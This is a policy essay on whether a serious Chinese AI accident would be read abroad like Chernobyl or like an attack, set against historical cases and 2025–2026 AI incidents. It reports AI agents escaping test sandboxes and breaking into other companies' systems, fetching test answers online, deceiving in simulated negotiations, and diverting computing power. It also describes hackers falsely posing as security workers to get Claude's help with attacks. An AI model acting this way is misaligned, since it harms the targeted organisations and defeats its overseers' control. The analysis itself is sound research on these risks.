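| He Jiankui, 2018 | Press reports and He's own announcement | Three children, effects unknown | No | Yes | Existing American ban kept, calls for a moratorium |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Chinese reports of an outbreak, origin still disputed | Millions worldwide | By some people, but US agencies reject a weapon | Yes | Hostility to China, and limits on risky research |

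The best predictor of caution was whether people believed their own country was doing the same dangerous thing. Having the same technology was not enough. The United States had waste tanks in 1978 and fighter aircraft in 1983, but its leaders insisted that American ones were different. Kyshtym later became a reason for caution, once officials had to take it seriously. People became cautious after Fukushima and the edited babies without being harmed themselves, and it made little difference whether the country responsible was a friend or a rival.

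People became hostile under a different condition, when they thought a rival had meant to do harm, had been building forbidden weapons or had hidden something that was killing them. They were indifferent when neither condition held, as with Kyshtym in the 1970s. A country can also react in both ways to the same event. COVID-19 met both conditions, and Americans became more hostile to China while their government restricted its own laboratories.

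The general state of relations explains the hostility almost as well. Sverdlovsk, flight 007 and COVID-19 all happened when relations with the country responsible were bad. Only He Jiankui's experiment clearly separates the two explanations, because it became public during a trade war and still caused little hostility towards China as a country. One case is very weak evidence, especially since Beijing imprisoned the scientist.

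Six cases are too few to settle the matter. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, so most combinations do not appear in the table. Most of the evidence for what people believed also comes from the speeches and decisions that the belief is supposed to explain. And the table includes these accidents because they became famous, which leaves out foreign accidents that nobody reacted to. It could easily have included others, such as the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to tell their neighbours which dangerous chemicals they kept. Bhopal fits the pattern well, but a West Virginia plant owned by the same company also had a leak before the law passed, so the foreign accident may not have been the only cause.

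## How have Chinese AI advances, attacks and failures been read so far?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on computers by itself to carry out a task, such as writing a program or searching for a supplier. An open-weight model is a model whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers test risky abilities in a test environment, or sandbox, a closed-off set of computers meant to keep the model away from the outside world.

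Since January 2025, China has been the source of two startling AI advances, one reported attack and a series of small failures by AI agents. No Chinese AI accident has yet done major harm abroad, so reactions to these failures are weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster. The most serious AI accident of 2026 was American, and China's response to it is some evidence of how a country interprets a rival's AI accident.

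### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released in full only the month before. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded research, staff and earlier experiments, but many people took it as the whole cost.

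A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about $590 billion of its market value in a day, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The American investor Marc Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump said R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Unlike Sputnik, which showed that the Soviet Union was ahead in at least one area, R1 showed only that China was not as far behind as Americans had thought. Investors also feared that good AI might need fewer expensive chips, a worry that had no equivalent in 1957.

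Politicians and regulators responded by trying to restrict Chinese AI. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and joint AI research with China, though Congress did not pass it. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app. None of these measures limited what American developers could build, so they did not show the caution about domestic technology that closing a West German reactor would have shown.

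It is harder to show that R1 made the United States race faster. On 21 January Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres, and two days later he ordered officials to remove obstacles to American AI development. Both came before the stock market fell and must have been in preparation before R1 appeared. The government had already decided to race, and R1 gave supporters of that decision a better argument.

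### Moonshot's Kimi K3

The second capability shock came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and typically matched or trailed the leading American models on standard tests. Moonshot published the model's parameters on 27 July.

According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), American technology stocks fell again and the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion among analysts of Chinese technology, Aqib Zakaria said that everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid". They had believed for months that the United States was pulling further ahead.

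Some of this fear was excessive, at least as far as hacking was concerned. A preliminary joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models, found K3 "significantly below" the most recent leading models at cyber tasks. The Chinese newspaper article 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026) gives the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American model |
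|---|---|---|
| Score for turning known software flaws into working attacks | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Successes at the hardest level, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company, on average | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 still did better than the other Chinese model in the assessment, and it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. It also helped with offensive work without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company was about to let anyone download a model that could do some real hacking and would not refuse, which could be read as recklessness as easily as strength.

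The British institute had warned that defenders had little time to prepare before abilities like those of the best closed models became available without the same safeguards. In the podcast, Zakaria worried that the Chinese government had no system for catching a dangerous model before its developer released it, and a colleague replied that regulators were probably in closer contact with the companies than the written rules suggest. But most of the argument was about who was winning. Chatham House complained that the proposed remedies restricted which countries could have which models but didn't address what the models could do.

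A ban on Chinese models would also be expensive. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Many American companies have built their products on Chinese AI, so they could not give it up as cheaply as a West German in 1986 could stop buying Ukrainian vegetables.

### The hacking campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that hackers had used the model to attack about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It had detected the campaign in September and was highly confident that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. The hackers had falsely told Claude they were doing legitimate security work. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people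 stepping in at a few decision points. The hackers broke into a small number of the targets. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

This was the clearest aggression shock in AI so far, since nobody suggested that the hackers had acted by mistake. Much of the public argument was about American AI companies, although we would expect such a shock to produce anger at China and little else.

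Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote that AI was going to "destroy us" unless the country made regulation an immediate priority. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians into passing rules that would drive out open-weight models. Both LeCun and Anthropic had an interest in the answer, since Meta released such models and competed with Anthropic. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

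The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a December hearing, but no federal limits on AI developers followed. Four weeks after the report, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which he thought were holding the industry back. He had wanted to do that for months, and the attack evidently did not change his mind.

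The argument turned to what America itself was doing because the attackers had used an American tool. In the earlier cases, people became cautious when they believed their own country was doing the same dangerous thing. If a Soviet agent had sabotaged an American reactor, people would have asked about the plant's security as well as the Soviet Union. An attack can therefore lead to calls for caution at home, though in this case the calls had no effect.

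Attributing the attack also depended to an unusual degree on one company, Anthropic, because only it had the full records of what the hackers had asked Claude to do. People who distrusted Anthropic could therefore dismiss the scale of the attack. Nobody could dismiss Chernobyl in this way in 1986, because several Swedish laboratories could measure the fallout independently and anyone with a Geiger counter could check them.

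### Misbehaving Chinese agents

In early August 2026 Frontier Security, an American security company, announced that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. The model was supposed to solve security problems unaided, but it found that it could still reach a website where programmers share code, and fetched the answers from there. K3 was rather mediocre at hacking compared with the best American models, but Frontier Security's chief executive said in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) that the incident showed it lacked safeguards, which made it "a very good hacking model".

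The British AI Security Institute, whose software Frontier Security had used for the test, called Frontier Security's account inaccurate and irresponsible and said the company had set the test up wrongly. Frontier Security answered that it had used the default settings. Both may have been partly right, since a weakness in the setup does not explain why the model exploited it. Moonshot declined to comment, but it had warned in a July technical report that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may cheat.

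American models had done worse in the previous weeks. The table draws on 每日经济新闻 and two accounts of a British government test, AISI's *Incident Report* and Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

| Whose models | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face | 29 members of the House of Representatives demanded an explanation |
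| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations during tests | 22 members of the House asked what safeguards the company had added |
| Meta | Reached the internet during a test through a flaw in another company's service | The incident was still under investigation in August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by the British institute | Acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs | The institute contained the incident within about an hour and published a report |
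| Moonshot | Fetched the answers to a test from a public website | The tester and the British institute argued over whose fault it was |

Senator Bernie Sanders then wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause the development of new models. He did not write to Moonshot, although the report on K3 had been out for several days, because K3 had attacked nobody and an American senator has much more influence over American companies. The K3 case therefore shows only that a harmless Chinese accident attracted little political attention when worse ones had just happened at home, not that Americans are indifferent to Chinese accidents.

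*China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by AsiaOne, draws on more than 200 documents and identifies at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most of the studies were controlled experiments, and many of the researchers were deliberately looking for failures. Reuters found no evidence that any such agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or avoided being shut down.

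In one experiment, Chinese researchers had AI agents compete for a simulated business contract. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim about their abilities in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. Once the agents could learn from earlier rounds, the rate of deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The American models in the experiment behaved in much the same way.

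A less artificial case involved ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. Without being told to, it connected to an outside machine and diverted some of the company's computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped this. According to Amir (2026), in *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, Tencent admitted in October that agents it was testing had tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. They were trying to find out which gate people use to enter a zoo. Both companies are Chinese, so foreigners had little reason to care.

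The most ambiguous case involves Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The Canadian company Cohere asked one of them to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. The test environment had no internet connection, so no data got out. Such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts in that time.

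Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. If Alibaba had trained the model on machines that regularly sent files to that server, the model might have learned to do the same, which would be carelessness rather than spying. Carelessness looks more likely, because the company's own server seems an odd choice for a secret operation, but that is only a guess. Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its models to governments that want to avoid foreign ones.

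Kelley argued that people judging a single event with two plausible causes tend to fall back on what they already believe. A model that sends files to Beijing looks the same from outside whether its makers were careless or malicious, so anyone who expects China to spy will see spying. A leaking reactor, by contrast, could not be mistaken for an attack for long.

For most of the other failures, the evidence points to the technology more than to China. Chatham House notes that the British institute found every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, whoever had built it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American companies were seeing, "in less capable systems". In Kelley's terms, consensus was high. Westerners had one partial meltdown of their own to compare with Chernobyl in 1986, whereas by 2026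 Americans had several worse incidents of their own to compare with K3. It would therefore have been hard to argue that only careless Chinese engineers lose control of AI.

Foreigners may also be unaware of the worst Chinese cases. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents in China might not be publicly reported, and Chinese companies have not faced the whistleblowers and public scrutiny that American ones have. An AI failure inside a company's own network also doesn't spread evidence across borders the way a reactor accident does, even if the government wants to hide it.

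### How China read an American accident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test the week before. They had found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, reached the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

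The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards stopped them from processing the attackers' commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) uses this to argue against sorting AI models into good and bad by country. The episode also helped Chinese developers, who had been promoting open-weight models partly as tools for cyber defence.

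China was then in the same position as the West in 1986, when a rival country had an accident with a technology the West was also developing. But China had suffered no harm, so the closest comparison is with the United States, which received almost no fallout from Chernobyl.

The best-known Chinese response was dismissive, though it addressed a proposal by Amodei rather than the accident itself. In September he called for AI companies worldwide to slow down, with China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a Cold War tactic.

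Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had also said that democracies should keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. France would not have welcomed a Soviet engineer's proposal in 1986 that everybody stop building reactors while the Soviet Union kept its lead in them. Rejecting a rival's proposal doesn't show that the Chinese government thought the danger was imaginary. Trump, who governed the country where the accident happened, called fears of extinction a "hoax" that same month.

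Other Chinese officials took the danger seriously, but one worried about losing control of the technology and another about a rival using it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, said that models escaping from tests showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not say whether she meant American companies, Chinese ones or both. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An internet regulator and a spy chief would probably disagree in roughly this way in any country.

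Later that month China published the third version of its AI safety framework, a guidance document for developers and regulators. It covers the risks of AI agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It says AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance in case this exceeds human control. Much of this caution predates the accident, though the timing suggests a reaction to it. The first version, in September 2024, had already described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control, and the second followed a year later. In May 2026, two months before the accident, regulators issued guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Even President Xi's widely reported statement that AI must remain under human control came on 17 July, four days before OpenAI disclosed anything.

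The internet regulator's website carried a more strongly worded expert commentary on the second version. According to The Straits Times, the commentary said the framework's principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and it referred to AI "breaking loose". A commentary is not a law, and China's latest Five-Year Plan makes putting AI to use one of its main development strategies, according to The News International. But the regulator would be unlikely to publish such a warning if the leadership regarded the subject as American propaganda.

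These statements show that Chinese officials did not simply blame American carelessness. But nobody has identified a limit on Chinese developers that resulted from the accident, so it isn't clear that the accident made China more cautious. The two governments did agree at their September summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might not yet be advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worried the Americans. He said they "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). He may have been half joking, and he also said that China had to balance development against managing the risk. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would benefit if Chinese developers sped up.

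The Hugging Face accident displayed an American lead in AI, whereas Chernobyl revealed no Soviet lead in nuclear power for the West to catch up with. Models that can find an unknown flaw and break into another company are dangerous because they are good at hacking. Some cynics accused OpenAI of publicising the incident to advertise how powerful its models were. For a country that is behind, an accident like this can be both a recklessness shock and a capability shock, and Xu's remark shows how easily seeing it as a capability shock can turn a warning into a reason to catch up.

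## Would a serious Chinese AI accident be read like Chernobyl or like an attack?

Western governments would probably suspect an attack first. They would accept that it was an accident only if investigators could show that nobody had ordered the harm. Swedish scientists settled that question about Chernobyl within hours in 1986, but with AI it could take months, because the best evidence may be in a Chinese company's records. An accident would make Western governments more cautious about their own AI only if people believed that a Western model could have done the same thing.

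### Who expects an AI Chernobyl?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the most direct comparison in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They begin with Chernobyl, writing that while the superpowers were preoccupied with nuclear weapons, the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War came from an obscure power station, where simple safety measures failed and an authoritarian government then handled the crisis badly.

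In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley called China a "hotbed for AI catastrophe", much as the Soviet Union had been for nuclear catastrophe. About 80 per cent of Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Kelley thought the real danger lay in the causes of this optimism: a loose safety culture, a willingness to try what Americans would consider too risky, and a habit of hiding disasters, which prevents people from learning from them. Chinese authorities had harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about SARS, COVID-19 and contaminated blood.

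Drexel and Kelley's argument about Chinese secrecy has held up better than their argument about Chinese carelessness. China has done a lot to prepare for AI emergencies since their article appeared, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI. Most of the rules still deal with content and ordinary security, and measures to prevent a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. But the worst known AI accidents of 2026 were American, though Drexel and Kelley could reply that China would be more likely to conceal its own.

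Other people compare a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl without saying where it would happen. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that one AI chief executive expects only a Chernobyl-scale disaster to move governments to act. Russell's account is second-hand, but The Economist also reported in early 2026 that AI chief executives feared a Chernobyl-style event, according to Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge preferred to compare AI with airships, which lost their appeal after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. The Hindenburg was German, so that was also a foreign accident, although aeroplanes would have replaced airships anyway.

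In June 2026, experts warned that AI competition without cooperation carried cybersecurity risks potentially catastrophic for both China and the United States. A scientist at MIT told Wired that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment," according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

Some American writers think the danger is the caution that would follow an accident. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, addressed to the Trump administration, warns that one large disaster could destroy public trust, bring in heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States. It recommends modest precautions to prevent this, such as keeping government experts who can test models and setting up a central system for reporting AI incidents. It also cites an estimate that countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants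 after Chernobyl. Like other before-and-after comparisons, that figure probably exaggerates the effect of an accident.

These sources differ greatly on who would change their behaviour after an accident. Russell's executive and Just Security both expect a backlash against AI in general. Drexel and Kelley place the accident in China, and most of their proposals are aimed at China too, including monitoring its laboratories, restricting its access to advanced chips and setting international norms that it may not follow. Kelley did say that democracies should build their own safety frameworks and share lessons from their mistakes. But although he and Drexel drew the closest parallel with Chernobyl, they did not argue that a Chinese accident would, or should, slow down American AI.

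### The case for a Chernobyl reading

The argument that the West would react as it did in 1986 has four premises: Western AI uses the same methods that would have failed in the Chinese system, the harm would reach other countries, the public is already worried, and a safety movement is ready to act.

The first premise is the strongest. Chinese and American AI agents have misbehaved in much the same ways, and they resemble each other much more than the RBMK resembled a Western power reactor. Regulators also worry about the same dangers. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's safety framework, the European Union's code of practice and California's AI law all cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control.

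Western companies could answer as the nuclear industry did, by saying that their products have safeguards the Chinese ones lack. They would have some evidence, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting. But one of those companies would be OpenAI, whose models have already escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

A Chinese AI accident could also cause harm abroad, because an agent in Shanghai can reach a computer in Lisbon as easily as one across the street. An American model has already done something similar on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company had no evidence that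 the model had reached individual patients' records. Few people would suspect the United States of attacking Australia's health service, but a Chinese company disclosing the same thing would have more trouble convincing people it was an accident.

So this premise helps the case less than it seems to. Harm in Europe would make Europeans pay attention, but it would also give them a reason to suspect an attack. It may also not be needed to make them cautious, since Germany turned further away from nuclear power after Fukushima, an accident that did not harm Germany.

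The third premise is that people are already worried. Just Security notes that most Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. But existing worry can limit how far opinion moves, as it probably did in the United States after Chernobyl. The accidents of 2026 may likewise have limited how much further opinion on AI can move. A Chinese accident might then change few minds but give people who already wanted limits a better argument for them.

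The movement is larger than it was when Drexel and Kelley wrote. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics before the September summit. Amodei had asked for a worldwide slowdown, and Senator Sanders had asked three American companies to pause. California and New York have also passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents, and tightening an existing law is usually quicker than writing a new one.

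The federal government is the obvious obstacle to greater American caution about AI. Tangermann quotes Vice President Vance dismissing worries about AI safety as "hand-wringing" and Defense Secretary Hegseth promising to "accelerate like hell". West German opponents of nuclear power also faced a hostile national government, and in 1986 they made more progress with some of the state governments. If the United States followed that pattern, states like California and New York would become more cautious about AI before the federal government did.

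### The case for an attack reading

The United States and China are now competing over AI, whereas civil nuclear power was outside the superpower contest. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Bessent was talking about attacks, but after an accident a government could likewise argue that it needs better models because Chinese ones are dangerous.

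This argument is more reasonable for AI than it would have been for reactors, because a better AI model can find and repair the software flaws that a runaway agent would use. But someone still has to install the repairs, and many hospitals run old software. A government rushing to stay ahead might also cut short the tests that would catch the same fault in its own models.

The United States might respond to a Chinese AI accident as it did with its weapons reactors after Chernobyl, when the Department of Energy gave up the plutonium reactor it could spare but kept making the tritium it needed. Hardly anyone in Washington thinks the country has more AI than it needs. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and in November he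 opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). If his administration became more cautious at all, it would probably prefer more testing and reporting to a pause.

The second reason to expect an accident to be read as an attack is that a runaway agent looks like a hacker. When it helps with its task, the agent breaks into computers, steals passwords and hides the evidence. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that distrustful powers could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The two governments have not agreed which incidents deserve a warning or how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

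In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly moved to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI system's false output, according to military sources cited by CNN. TechSpot repeated the account in *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026), a headline that probably exaggerates, since an interception is a long way from a war. But the error was about one ship, and facts about a ship are much easier to check than the purpose of a computer program.

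After Chernobyl, identifying the source of the radiation nearly settled whether the release was deliberate. Investigators of an AI incident have to establish who made the model, who was running it and what they told it to do. The developer and the operator can be in different countries. In 2025 Chinese state hackers used an American model, and attackers anywhere could use a Chinese open-weight one. A government could also release an agent to attack hospitals and claim that it had escaped.

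Even if other countries accepted that it was an accident, they might not be reassured. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country that loses control of its AI in a rush for superiority endangers every other country. Rivals may therefore threaten to sabotage such a project, with anything from covert interference in a model's training to physical damage to data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

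In Singer's equation, the threat is zero if nobody intends harm. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect reject it, because an uncontrolled AI can cause harm that nobody intends. A government that agreed with them could accept that a Chinese accident was an accident and still respond as it would to an enemy. But the same reasoning would justify Chinese sabotage after an American accident, so that government would also have a reason to make its own laboratories safer.

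The last argument is that if Westerners already believe Chinese companies are careless, they could blame the accident on that carelessness alone, without questioning OpenAI or Google. The G7 leaders did something similar when they vouched for their own reactors in May 1986. Blaming Chinese carelessness was easier in 2023, when Drexel and Kelley were writing, than it would be after a year of American accidents.

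A survey experiment could show how much each of these things matters. Researchers would give several groups of people the same report of an AI disaster, changing one detail at a time: whether somebody had ordered the harm, whether the agent was Chinese or American, and whether its makers had given a warning. They would then ask whether people supported retaliation against China and limits on AI at home. The brain-imaging studies that Landau-Wells reviewed suggest that intent would matter most for retaliation, but they provide little evidence about limits at home.

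### The incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have agreed on one measure that might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House says the channel is for "SI incidents", because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese State Council calls them AI incidents. The difference could matter if officials have to decide quickly whether the channel covers an incident in which a mediocre agent has wrecked a hospital network.

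The governments have said little about how the channel will work. China's statement on the summit was one page long and gave few details (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November Bessent said that either government should be able to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes found nothing public on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

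The 1986 convention on early notification is a useful comparison:

| | Notification convention, 1986 | US–China channel, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
| Who hears about it | The countries at risk and the IAEA | The other government |
| How soon | Immediately | Promptly, according to Bessent, with no public deadline |
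| What the sender must explain | Cause, material released, weather, readings and protective steps | Nothing specified in public |
| Legal force | A treaty without penalties | A summit agreement with no published duties |

Despite its loopholes, the convention means that a country breaches it by staying silent about a nuclear accident it covers. As far as is publicly known, neither China nor the United States has specifically promised to tell the other about a runaway AI agent.

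Some specialists prefer a voluntary channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends one that imposes no enforceable commitments, carries only technical information and stays in regular use between emergencies. Governments that distrust each other are more likely to join such a channel, and officials who exchange routine messages every month will know whom to call in an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly suggest copying the two countries' regular talks on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks have lasted when the meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides benefited.

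The main worry is that China will not answer when the United States calls about an accident. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States, China did not pick up an American call on a crisis line. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) cites that episode, but it also includes an interview with an expert, Zhao, who thinks China typically favours private, direct contact when it is seriously worried about escalation. The unanswered call fits Zhao's view if Beijing thought the balloon was embarrassing but not dangerous. An AI accident could easily be both. Local officials might also hide it from Beijing at first, and Beijing might then hide it from Washington.

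A message that an agent has escaped is also of little use unless the recipient can check it and judge what it means. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The channel would also link only Washington and Beijing, so a European country would have to learn of a Chinese accident from one of them or from patients in its own hospitals.

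### Imagining a hospital shutdown in Europe

Suppose a Chinese company is testing a new AI agent on its own computers and tells it to improve its score on a set of medical questions. The agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a firm that supplies hospitals with record-keeping software, and deletes the backups to make room for its own files. Sixty hospitals in Germany, France and the Netherlands lose their patient records. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances take people to other towns, and several patients die.

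Nobody has data on how people would react to a serious Chinese AI accident, so the table contains guesses based on the historical cases and on how China and the United States have behaved so far.

| | China discloses promptly | China stays silent | China responds, but the evidence is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Criminals or a hostile state, then perhaps a Chinese accident | Criminals or a hostile state | Criminals or a hostile state |
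| Day 7 | Mostly an accident, with some doubters | Probably a Chinese attack | Whatever people already thought of China |
| Day 60 | Carelessness with a technology that Europe also uses | An attack, or an accident that China covered up | Still unsettled, with hostility to China growing |

The first day would look much the same in all three cases. Criminals often lock hospital records and demand money, so hospital managers would expect a ransom note. They would be busy with patients, and few would wonder whether an AI had acted on its own.

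#### If China discloses promptly

In the first case, the company notices within hours and tells its government, which warns Washington through the new channel and the European governments directly. The company also publishes the instructions it gave the agent and the internet addresses the agent was using, so hospitals can block it.

European rules encourage this kind of openness. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who don't sign must show that they meet the law's requirements another way. The code might not help in this case, because the company was still testing the agent and may not have been selling it in Europe.

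A warning would not convince everyone, since a clever attacker might send one too, but other evidence could help. The agent might also have damaged Chinese hospitals, much as Chernobyl contaminated Soviet farms. There would be no ransom demand, and an agent that destroys backups to do better on a quiz does not look like a military operation. If the company let outside researchers run the model, they could see whether it did the same thing again. This would be the closest equivalent to the Swedish filters of 1986, because people who trusted neither government could check the result.

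By the second month, this version could look a lot like Chernobyl. Beijing would probably punish the company's managers, as it punished He Jiankui, and some people would conclude that the problem was one bad company. Others would ask which other agents could get into a hospital. Europe buys much of its AI from American companies, so its hospitals would have good reason to want limits on American agents too. American politicians could more easily treat the accident as a foreign problem, unless similar accidents were still happening at home.

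#### If China stays silent

In the second case, the company hides the accident or the government tells it to say nothing. European investigators find the agent's files a few days later and recognise a Chinese model, but they cannot tell whether anyone ordered the damage.

Chinese silence about an AI accident would remove much of the evidence that it was an accident, which Soviet silence about Chernobyl did not do. Ministers elsewhere would be under pressure to name a culprit, and a leader who had gone on television and called the event an act of war would find it hard to retract. Reagan committed himself to the harshest interpretation of the Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines flight 007 within days.

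This version is also the most dangerous. European governments might ask the United States to help them strike back at computers in China, and China would then be defending itself against what it saw as an unprovoked attack. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That should slow escalation a little, although people can also start a conflict by mistake.

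If the truth came out by day 60, China would get little credit for not having caused the accident on purpose. People would be angry about the concealment, as many Americans were over COVID-19. They might still demand limits on AI at home, but sanctions and bans on Chinese models would probably come first.

#### If the evidence is disputed

In the third case, China answers questions, but its answers leave the cause unclear. The company says that a customer abroad was running the model. It hands over some records, but European experts notice that several hours are missing from them. One intelligence agency concludes with low confidence that the incident was an accident, while another suspects that Chinese hackers were testing a weapon.

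This seems the most likely of the three. A company facing enormous claims for damages has good reason to release only the information that helps it. European agencies also wouldn't want to reveal everything they know, because that could show China how they learned it.

By day 7, people who already expect China to attack would interpret the accident as an attack, while those who fear AI would think an AI was out of control. People argued about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak in much the same way for thirteen years, with no visible effect on the rules for American laboratories.

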